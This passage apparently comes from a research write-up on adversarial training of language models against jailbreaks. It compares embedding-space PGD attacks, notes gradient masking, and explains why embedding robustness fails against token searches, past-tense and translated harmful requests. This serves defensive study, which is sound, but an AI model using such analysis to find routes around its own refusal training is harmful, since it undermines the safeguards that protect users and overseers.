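| PGD on embeddings | 19.9% | not needed |
| PGD on embeddings, rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi, the corrected descent direction | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The overconfidence also defeated gradient-free attacks, which relied on the same probabilities, so they would not have revealed the masking. Without the rescaled gradients, PGD training on embeddings gave real but small gains of about 2 to 6 points across four attacks.

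### Which premises fail for tokens

Even if PGD found the worst perturbation in every embedding ball and training made all of those perturbations harmless, an attacker who searches over tokens could still succeed, because almost all the prompts they try are outside the balls. The premise that other attacks do no better than PGD fails for the same reason. PGD's restarts might all reach similar losses within a ball, but that wouldn't limit the losses a token search finds elsewhere.

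The link between loss and error is also weaker for text than for images. An attacker can search for each of the nine wrong answers a CIFAR-10 classifier could give, but a harmful request has countless harmful replies, and the training attack raises the probability of only one. A model can learn to make that reply very unlikely and still give another harmful one. The failures on past-tense and translated requests are direct evidence that robustness often doesn't carry over to new inputs.

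PGD could still be about as good as any other gradient attack inside a small embedding ball. Consistent with this, Xhonneux and colleagues found about the same robustness when they trained with a single full-sized step instead of ten, as one would expect if the loss is nearly linear at that radius. Hu and colleagues removed the radius and limited the attack only by its number of steps. The perturbation set then includes every prompt with the same number of tokens, so for the claim to hold, PGD would have to do as well as any search over those prompts. A few gradient steps from one starting prompt are unlikely to do that.
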